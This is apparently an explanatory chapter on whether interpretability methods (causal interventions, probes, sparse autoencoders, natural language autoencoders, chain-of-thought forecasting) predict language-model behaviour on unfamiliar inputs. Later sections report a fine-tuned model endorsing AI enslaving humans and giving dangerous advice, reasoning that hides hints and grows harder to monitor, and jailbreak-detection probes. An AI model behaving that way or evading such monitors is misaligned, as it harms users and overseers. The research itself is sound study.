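People know how well a surrogate agrees with a network only on the inputs they have tested. Researchers who can see the network's internals can also work out how it computes its answers to familiar inputs, then check whether the same computation runs on a new one. If it does, their existing explanation may still apply. If it doesn't, the network reached its answer in some other way, and that answer deserves less trust.

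*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies within a range, for example whether an item costs between $5 and $10.

### Finding a mechanism by swapping activations

The work starts with a high-level causal model, which is a proposed series of steps between input and output. For the price task it has two true-or-false variables:

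P = the price is above the lower limit,
Q = the price is below the upper limit,

and the answer is "yes" if both are true. A network could also solve the task in other ways. It might find the midpoint of the range and check how far the price is from it, or it might store the whole range as a single item and look the price up in it. All these procedures give the right answer every time, so nobody can tell them apart from the answers alone.

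Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tested whether certain activations hold the price range or P, which is whether the price is above the lower limit. They used interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the network answers "no" for a range of $2 to $8 and a price of $1, and "yes" for a range of $3 to $9 and a price of $5. The researchers copy some activations from the $5 run into the $1 run and let the network finish. If those activations hold P, the network now treats the $1 price as above the lower limit, and since $1 is also below $8, the answer should change to "yes". If they hold the range of $3 to $9, the answer should stay "no", because $1 is outside that range too.

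A variable seldom has a neuron to itself, so the researchers copy only the part of the activations that lies along certain directions. For a variable stored along one direction q of length 1, the swap is

new = base + [q · (source − base)] q,

where "base" is the list of activations in the run being altered and "source" is the list in the other run. With two neurons, let q be (0.6, 0.8), the base (3, 1) and the source (0, 2). The source is 1 unit lower than the base along q, so the new activations are (2.4, 0.2). Everything perpendicular to q stays as it was.

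A method called distributed alignment search finds the directions by performing many swaps and adjusting the directions until the network's outputs match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the underlying theory, in which a causal model is, roughly, an abstraction of a network if matching changes to the two always have matching effects. Large networks rarely meet this standard. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers therefore settle for an approximate abstraction and report the share of swaps that turn out as predicted.

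Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that answered 85% of their price questions correctly. At the best location they found, swapping the result of the lower-limit check gave the predicted answer 90% of the time, and a causal model with both limit checks reached 86%. The midpoint model reached 70% and the stored-range model 72%, compared with about 60% for random directions. Alpaca therefore seems to check the price against the limits.

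Such a flexible search can also find meaningless patterns. In a network with random weights, which could not do the task, the search found directions that gave the predicted answer up to 69% of the time, about as often as a program that always gives the most common answer. That figure fell to 0% on changed prompts. The directions in Alpaca passed the same tests. Directions found with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 to $5.51, and the score for both checks together fell only from 86% to 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

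A model may use the same mechanism for right and wrong answers, which would make it harder to judge an answer by its mechanism. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, swaps still gave the predicted answer 71% of the time, and at much the same locations. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that Alpaca was using the same mechanism, and think it may have narrowly missed the right answer.

### Checking a single new answer

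Huang and colleagues turn swapping into a test of individual answers, which they call counterfactual simulation. They begin with familiar prompts that the network answered correctly. Now someone asks about a range of £5 to £10 and a price of £12. To check whether the network compared the price with the upper limit in its usual way, the researchers copy the activations that should hold Q from this run into a familiar run, such as one with a range of $3 to $9 and a price of $6. The familiar answer was "yes". If the copied activations carry "not below the upper limit", the answer should become "no". They repeat this with k familiar prompts b₁ to b_k and compute

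score(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ match(x, bᵢ),

where match is 1 if the output after the swap is the predicted one and 0 if it isn't. If 18 of 20 swaps turn out as predicted, the score is 0.9. They then do the same for P. (Llama seems to take a shortcut here. When a price is below the lower limit, it apparently answers "no" without checking the upper one.)

The price task is an easy way to explain the method, but the method is hardly necessary there because anyone can check whether £12 lies between £5 and £10. It is more useful when the right answer is unknown, as when the network names the country a city is in. The causal model for this task has one variable, the country, between the city and the answer. The researchers copy the value of that variable from the new prompt into runs on familiar prompts and check whether the network still gives the same country. If the answer stays the same across many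 of these runs, it is more likely to be right.

Their other method, value probing, needs less computation. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a variable's value from the activations that hold it. The score for a new prompt is the highest probability the probe assigns to any value. The researchers expect low scores for activations that lie between two values and for those outside the region that familiar prompts occupy. The second expectation is doubtful for a linear probe with two values, because its confidence rises with distance from the boundary between them, much as in Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU classifiers. An activation far outside the familiar region can therefore get a high score.

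Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a network is usually right. But counterfactual simulation needs k runs of the network for each answer it checks, while output confidence needs only one.

### Ten changes to familiar prompts

The researchers tried both methods on five tasks, changing the prompts for each task in two ways that lowered the network's accuracy.

| Task | Changes to the prompt |
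|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is within a range | A different currency; typing errors |
| Pick out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat | Chinese names; the sentence recast as a story with a question |
| Name the country a city is in | A prompt in another language; examples all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" |
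| Follow an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | Longer passages; a reworded question |

The drop in accuracy ranged from 1 percentage point on the longer passages to 27 points on the recast sentences. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and AUC-ROC measured how well a method told them apart. The baselines were output confidence and probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations the researchers had not chosen for any causal role.

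Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It scored 0.856 when the currency changed and 0.997 with Chinese names, compared with 0.631 and 0.767 for output confidence. Value probing was less reliable and scored only 0.611 with Chinese names.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the prompts became harder for the network. In one version of the country task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the network answered 89% of questions correctly, and the two methods performed about equally well, with confidence scoring 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932. When it was Suriname, the network's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931. A test on only the Vietnamese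 examples would have given no reason to prefer counterfactual simulation, the more demanding method.

The currency result probably makes confidence look like a weaker predictor than it generally is. The network answers price questions in free text, often at some length, so it is hard to say which words' probabilities should count as its confidence. On familiar price questions, the probability of the word "yes" or "no" scored 0.498, no better than guessing.

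### Where the advantage disappears

Confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation on both the longer Harry Potter passages (0.931 to 0.860) and exam questions in their familiar form (0.810 to 0.785). The exam covers 57 subjects, and its questions share little except their multiple-choice format. The researchers' only causal model for the exam describes how the network tracks the position of its chosen option. That model leaves out how the network works out the answer, which is where many of the network's mistakes must arise.

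The method needs a known mechanism because the mechanism determines which activations to copy and what should happen afterwards. Huang and colleagues took all five causal models from earlier research. They argue that partial knowledge is still useful, and their results on exam questions with the misleading extra option support this (0.810, against 0.770 for confidence). But even a variable that clearly affects the answer may not predict well whether the answer is right. Some activations in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted errors poorly, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

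Searching for directions assumes that the network stores each variable along straight lines, so the search may miss a variable stored in another way.

The new prompts were "out-of-distribution" relative to the task's mechanism. Huang and colleagues define the shift this way because researchers often cannot inspect a language model's training data. The experiments show that a mechanism found on one kind of prompt can help predict errors on another. But Llama's training text almost certainly contains prices in pounds, so the experiments are weaker evidence about inputs like the four-year-old, which have no counterpart in the training data.

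The toy version of the hospital's model shows how swapping could miss part of the computation for the child. For adults, the score equals the severity. Suppose the hospital copies the child's severity of 0.5 into an adult's run. The output becomes 0.5, exactly as the causal model predicts, so the network has computed her severity in the usual way. But her own score was 0.1, because a neuron that switches on only when the child box is ticked lowered it. In the adult's run the box is empty, so that neuron stays off. Swapping tests whether the network computes the usual variable from a new input, but the rest of the computation runs on a familiar input. To catch the extra neuron, the hospital must also compare the result with the child's actual score, as Huang and colleagues do in the country task.

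If training had shrunk the weight c to zero, both scores would be 0.5 and she would pass even that check, but 0.5 could still be medically wrong. Huang and colleagues can treat a familiar mechanism as a sign of a correct answer because the rule for price ranges is the same in pounds as in dollars, but nobody has shown that pneumonia follows the same rule in children as in adults.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

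Huang and colleagues ask whether a network's answer to a single prompt is right. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, try to predict which of several possible rules a network will follow on a whole class of new inputs, using only its internal activations on familiar inputs.

In one study, researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The new strings, such as `)(`, satisfied only the counting rule.

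The transformers had one, two or three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a setting that shrinks unused weights during training. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 always followed the counting rule. Another 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, but only three always did. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data could shift a model's results on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

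Eighteen models instead accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They could not have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the familiar strings that break both rules. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early in training, because many of the other one-layer models gave the same results on new strings for a time before they switched to counting. In the finished models, some other mechanism overrides the shortcut on familiar strings but not on new ones.

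The hospital's weight c raises the same difficulty. An explanation of these 18 models based on familiar strings could omit the first bracket and still be entirely accurate about those strings.

What a network learns also depends on how varied its training data are. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on prompts in which particular tokens always played particular roles, then tested with the roles reversed. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained on a larger vocabulary succeeded, as if they had learned the rule and not just which token usually goes where.

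### Attention patterns that forecast the rule

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads at the end of each familiar string, where the model gives its answer. In the string `())(`, the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0. The third position breaks the nesting rule because its count is negative. Some heads consistently gave all such positions more attention than any other position, or gave all of them less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both positions that break the rule and positions that don't.

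Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

A stricter test compares the hierarchical heads with forecasts based only on the training settings. The researchers fitted several forecasts to 150 models and tested them on the other 120. The heads gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85, but a forecast from depth, width and weight decay alone reached 0.95. When the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the models used for fitting, the heads scored 0.73 and the settings 0.54, which is little better than guessing. Looking inside the models was therefore most useful when they differed in this way from the models used for fitting, although the heads were also less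 reliable in that case.

The researchers then tested whether the heads caused the behaviour that their presence predicted. They made every head attend evenly to the whole string. One of the two main kinds of hierarchical head had always attended to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less often after the change. The other kind had attended to those positions only if the string also ended on one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Models with these heads followed the rule *more* often after the change, so the heads had been reducing the behaviour that their presence predicted.

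That result holds when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, removing either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads of the second kind also changed their behaviour on the new strings and attended to the rule-breaking positions. There is good evidence that a head can predict a rule and oppose it, but it is less clear that this happens with the heads used for the forecast.

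The effect of ablation on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on new ones. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on new strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones, which would match what Ye found in networks that sort longer lists.

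In another experiment, 79 larger transformers turned English statements into questions. The familiar statements fitted two rules: moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only the second rule gives a grammatical question. A model was more likely to follow that rule if one of its early heads attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar statements. Predicting that the 59 models with such a head would follow it had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the grammatical rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Using the heads to predict behaviour improved on this only modestly, and removing them barely changed what the models did.

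### Whether an explanation must be causal

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, even if the parts it describes don't produce that behaviour. They compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers, without editing anyone's genes. Experiments that do edit genes can mislead because the editing disturbs other processes in the cell. Li and colleagues see no reason why it should be easier to isolate one mechanism in a neural network. Philosophers of science call this position instrumentalism, the view that a theory's purpose is to predict what people observe, whether or not the things it describes are real.

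Wu and colleagues take the opposite view, that explanation methods should be judged by how well they identify a model's true causal mechanisms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this view by separating three questions that researchers often treat as one. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

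- Do certain activations go along with refusal? A probe can answer this, but the activations might only accompany the real cause.
- Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? An intervention can answer this for the prompts tested.
- Would the change have made the model refuse one particular request that it in fact obeyed? To answer this, researchers must also specify what else in the computation stays fixed.

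In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. In a typical case, researchers change some activations, see the behaviour change, and claim to have found "the" mechanism, although other routes through the network might produce the same behaviour.

Critics of judging explanations by prediction alone mainly object that success on one set of inputs carries over to others only if we can rule out rival explanations that would also have succeeded on the first set. They point to probes that fail after a distribution shift and to edits of a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. A falling barometer reading predicts rain very well, for example, but the reading also falls when someone carries the barometer up a mountain. Someone who knew only its record of predicting rain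 would not foresee this false alarm, because they wouldn't know that it responds to air pressure.

That is a good reason to want causal knowledge, but causal experiments on familiar inputs have the same weakness. The correlation of 0.24 comes from interventions. Joshi and colleagues accept that an intervention supports conclusions only about the conditions tested, and they call for a theory of when causal effects carry over to new data. Until someone can apply such a theory to large networks, a causal finding about adults also has a limited range.

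Huang's and Li's results are compatible, although activations with a causal role were the better predictors in Huang's study and some good predictors worked against their rule in Li's. Huang and colleagues compare parts of a single network, using activations from the prompt in question, while Li and colleagues compare many networks. Across networks, a head can be a side effect of learning a rule and so indicate that the network has learned it. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a mathematics competition on robust reasoning, cites both studies.

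The appropriate standard depends on what someone needs. A hospital deciding whether to let its model score children at all wants a warning before the first child arrives. A reliable correlation would be enough for that, but finding one takes many trained models whose behaviour on children is already known. Once the model has given the four-year-old her 10%, the hospital needs to explain that answer rather than predict it, and a correlated trace could point to the wrong reason. In some of Li's models, such a trace would have led someone to attribute the rejection of a string to a head that was pushing towards acceptance.

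### A failure derived from a mechanism

A causal account can also pass the predictive test if researchers use it to predict that the model will fail on a particular input, and the model then fails on it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

Researchers studied how a language model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so it doesn't fit and the model should start a new line. The model receives text as numbered fragments, with no indication of how many characters each contains, so it has to work out the lengths itself.

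The researchers found that attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the fragments since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines and respond most strongly when the end of the line is near. The model combines several of these heads, because one alone gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the next word.

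Interventions supported this account. The count lies in a six-dimensional part of the activations. Deleting that part made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. Replacing the count of 42 with other values changed whether the model started a new line.

The researchers then examined the counting heads on a wider range of text. At a line break, these heads normally attend to the previous line break. In records of code changes, they sometimes attended instead to the symbols @@, which mark a place where the count of a line's length may need to restart. This suggested that putting @@ in ordinary prose might make the heads count from the wrong place and get the line's length wrong.

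The researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, but afterwards it no longer predicted the break correctly, and the heads did attend to @@. Inserting @@ also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

Any odd symbols might have had this effect, so they also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly symbols used in code, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt it more. This is a correlation, so a stronger test would be to restore the heads' normal attention and see whether the line break returned.

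*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability, and this example shows part of the reason. Gurnee and colleagues found the role of @@ by watching the same heads on a different kind of text, where the symbols were common, rather than by deducing it from ordinary prose. The hospital has no equivalent data, because none of its records shows how the relevant neurons respond to a child. It could still look for neurons that the child box feeds into, then enter invented records with the box ticked to see which of them activate and whether they raise or lower the score.

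## Whether internal features, probes and written accounts hold on new inputs

Gurnee and colleagues could predict when their model would misplace a line break because they had traced how it counts characters. Nobody has a comparable account of most things a large language model does. Suppose the hospital has a language model read the nurse's notes on the four-year-old and estimate her risk. Without knowing the mechanism, the hospital can still look for recognisable features in the model's activations, train a probe on the activations, or read a written account of what the model is doing. These methods take less work than tracing a mechanism, but researchers develop them on one collection of text, and they may not work on another.

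### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list of candidates:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the list of activations, z holds the strength of each candidate feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The W's are tables of weights and the b's are biases. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

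average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. A newer design, TopK, instead keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a typical point in a text.

Researchers usually label a feature by showing another language model some texts that activate it and asking what those texts have in common. The label summarises those texts, so it may not describe what the feature does on others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC-ROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell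 to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. We therefore can't conclude from the feature's inactivity that a French text doesn't mention a living room. Labels can also be wrong on familiar text. Another feature, labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989.

The same researchers compared probes on eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated sentences or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes that used selected SAE features often did worse on the shifted data than ordinary probes that used all the activations, possibly because some of the selected features were irrelevant. Removing the features that another language model rated least relevant raised the score by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drops caused by the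 shift, and the main problem was that the relevant features did not generalize to the shifted data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to work better on new inputs, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They tested this with probes that detect when a user is asking for help with something harmful. Some of the training prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 new test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

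A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results, scored 1.0 on familiar held-out prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features did well on the training prompts and familiar held-out prompts, but distinctly worse on the new ones.

This is partly because the SAE discards information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the real activations h, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar held-out prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the drop on new prompts only to 0.039. As with the simplified bracket networks, a test on familiar inputs would have missed most of this drop.

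Redundancy may be another reason. Suppose ten activations all indicate harmful intent in the training prompts, and a new jailbreak suppresses one of them. An ordinary probe that spreads its weight evenly over all ten loses a tenth of its signal, while a sparse probe that relies only on the suppressed activation loses all of it.

The comparison also understates how useful the SAE was. The researchers had used its features to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They removed this and similar clues before training, which probably helped the linear probe on the new prompts.

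### Different features from the same data

The features an SAE finds also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both (1 means identical directions).

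For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs had 131,000 features each and shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features had clear labels, so they were not just noise. The older design with the λ penalty gave more stable features than TopK.

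The tool used for explaining is itself underspecified, so the hospital could train two SAEs that reconstruct the model's activations equally well and get different lists of features for the four-year-old's notes. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that people should not treat its features as a complete list of those the model uses.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

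In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on concepts people can already name, but argue that they are especially good for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The question marks are an example. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar clue in a dataset of text written by humans and AI, where a feature that responded to full stops identified the AI text with a score of 0.82. They could also find it without an SAE, by checking which words most activated an ordinary probe. An SAE could still suggest what to investigate in the four-year-old's notes, provided the hospital then tests the suggestion another way.

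### What a probe adds to the answer

The linear probe's score of 0.999 is strong evidence that probes can work on new inputs, but it covers only one concept and one kind of shift. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, so it is only worth using if it reveals something the output does not.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a single edit, such as an added "not", made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC-ROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

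It would be easy to infer that the model concealed what it had worked out. But most of the information was already in its output. Before answering, the model computes a score for each possible word, and it answers "yes" if

margin = score("yes") − score("no")

is above zero. The margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC-ROC of 0.887. The trouble was that every margin was positive. If a valid conclusion gets a margin of 4 and an invalid one gets 2, the model says "yes" to both. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, a value the researchers fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

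| Model | Correct answers | AUC-ROC of the margin | AUC-ROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model gave fewer correct answers than the middle one because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". In the two larger models, the probe added only about 0.01 to the margin.

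The probe added more on a task that the smallest model could only partly do. The model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged a statement about where the ant ended up. With two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin scored 0.587. With four to six moves, they scored 0.581 and 0.538, so there was little for either to detect.

A probe can also succeed for a reason largely unrelated to the intended concept. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. That signal could mislead in a subject where true statements often sound odd. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible properties of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the activations. For the 4B model, with strict marking, the text properties scored 0.947 and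 the probe scored 0.818.

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, got better results with a more elaborate probe, a network with five million parameters trained to judge an answer from the final layer's activations and the attention patterns over the whole text. On competition mathematics by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a simple probe and 0.79 for a measure based on the output probabilities. When applied to a 4B model from the same family, it scored 0.93, close to the 0.96 of a version trained on that model. But the paper's main comparison did not include visible properties such as length, which had done well in Villuri's experiment, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the model's internals.

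The hospital should therefore check the model's output probabilities first. Training a probe to recognise correct estimates also requires cases with known outcomes, and the hospital has none for children.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) reviews evidence that this reasoning is often an unfaithful explanation of the answer. Hints planted in a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and editing the written steps often leaves the answer unchanged.

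Levy and colleagues tested whether this text can at least help to predict what a model will do. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose training data are public. One task was to forecast how often the model would repeat its answer if asked again. Another was to forecast how much less often it would give that answer without part of the prompt. To find the true values, they ran the model ten times on each original and each shortened prompt. A sentence matters a great deal if, for example, removing it reduces the number of runs that give the answer from nine in ten to three in ten.

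GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the model's written reasoning as ordinary English and forecast how the model would behave. A copy of OLMo trained on many such cases made better forecasts from the same text, and its forecasts got worse when the researchers left the reasoning out of its input. The reasoning therefore contains information about how the model behaves, but some of it is in patterns that an ordinary reader misses.

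The trained forecaster needed up to 600 steps of extra training to work on a new dataset, but none for new variants of a familiar one. This is less of an obstacle for the hospital than the shortage of medical outcomes, because the labels come from running the model. The hospital could invent notes about children, remove one sentence at a time and record how the model's answers change. After training on these records, the forecaster would predict the model's behaviour on children but would not explain it.

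Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in his *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

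This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. It now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Asking a model about its internal state is unreliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. Other details in its replies may have been made up. Because the injection is artificial, the success rate may differ for states that arise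 from ordinary text.

### Translating activations into words

A natural language autoencoder translates activations into text without relying on what the model chooses to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, V, receives a list of activations h and writes a short description. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both to minimise

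average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average activations. They first trained both copies on summaries of the text that had produced the activations, which gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. For example, when a text refers to a historical dynasty, the description may name a king the text never mentions. The wrong king could still help R because he belongs to the right topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring positions in the text.

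They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words in the description, then used R to convert both versions into activations. They pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference between the two. With a strong enough push, the new rhyme appeared about half the time.

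The method has helped explain unintended behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. For one such prompt, which mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

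On unfamiliar inputs, omissions may be harder to notice than false details. V and R learn from text similar to language models' training data, and even on such text, a fraction of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The description "Notes on a patient with mild pneumonia" might recover most of the activations for the four-year-old. If her age affected only a small part of the activations, the description could omit it, even if that part determined the estimate. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

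### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Further training on something apparently unrelated can also change a model's behaviour on new inputs. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without telling the user. None of the examples mentioned politics or the model's attitude to people.

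The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, and it gave some users dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave essentially none.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. The problem did not develop in a model fine-tuned on secure code, or in one fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the cause was probably what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The training was underspecified, because a model that is malicious only when writing code would fit the examples as well as one that is malicious in general.

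Researchers at OpenAI later gave an account in terms of internal features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad examples and used an SAE to find which features became more active. One of the most important features responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced similar misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misbehaviour. This is good causal evidence that fine-tuning strengthened a pattern the model already contained.

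The feature existed before the fine-tuning, so in principle someone could have monitored it from the start. But the researchers found it by comparing the original model with models that already misbehaved. Without those models, they would have had to pick it out of a very long list of features, with no reason to connect fictional villains with coding exercises. Another SAE might not have contained the feature, because the features depend heavily on the seed.

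Once people knew what to look for, forecasting became more realistic. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, find a direction v for a named trait, such as "evil", by comparing activations for answers that show the trait with activations for answers that do not. Before any fine-tuning, they compute

shift = average of (h_training − h_own) · v,

where h_training comes from the answers in the fine-tuning data and h_own from the model's own answers to the same prompts. A large shift predicted that fine-tuning on those data would strengthen the trait.

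Such a test covers only the traits on its list. It could have flagged the insecure code if that list had included malice, but before Betley's experiment, developers had little reason to check coding exercises for malice towards people.

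## Testing an explanation on unfamiliar inputs

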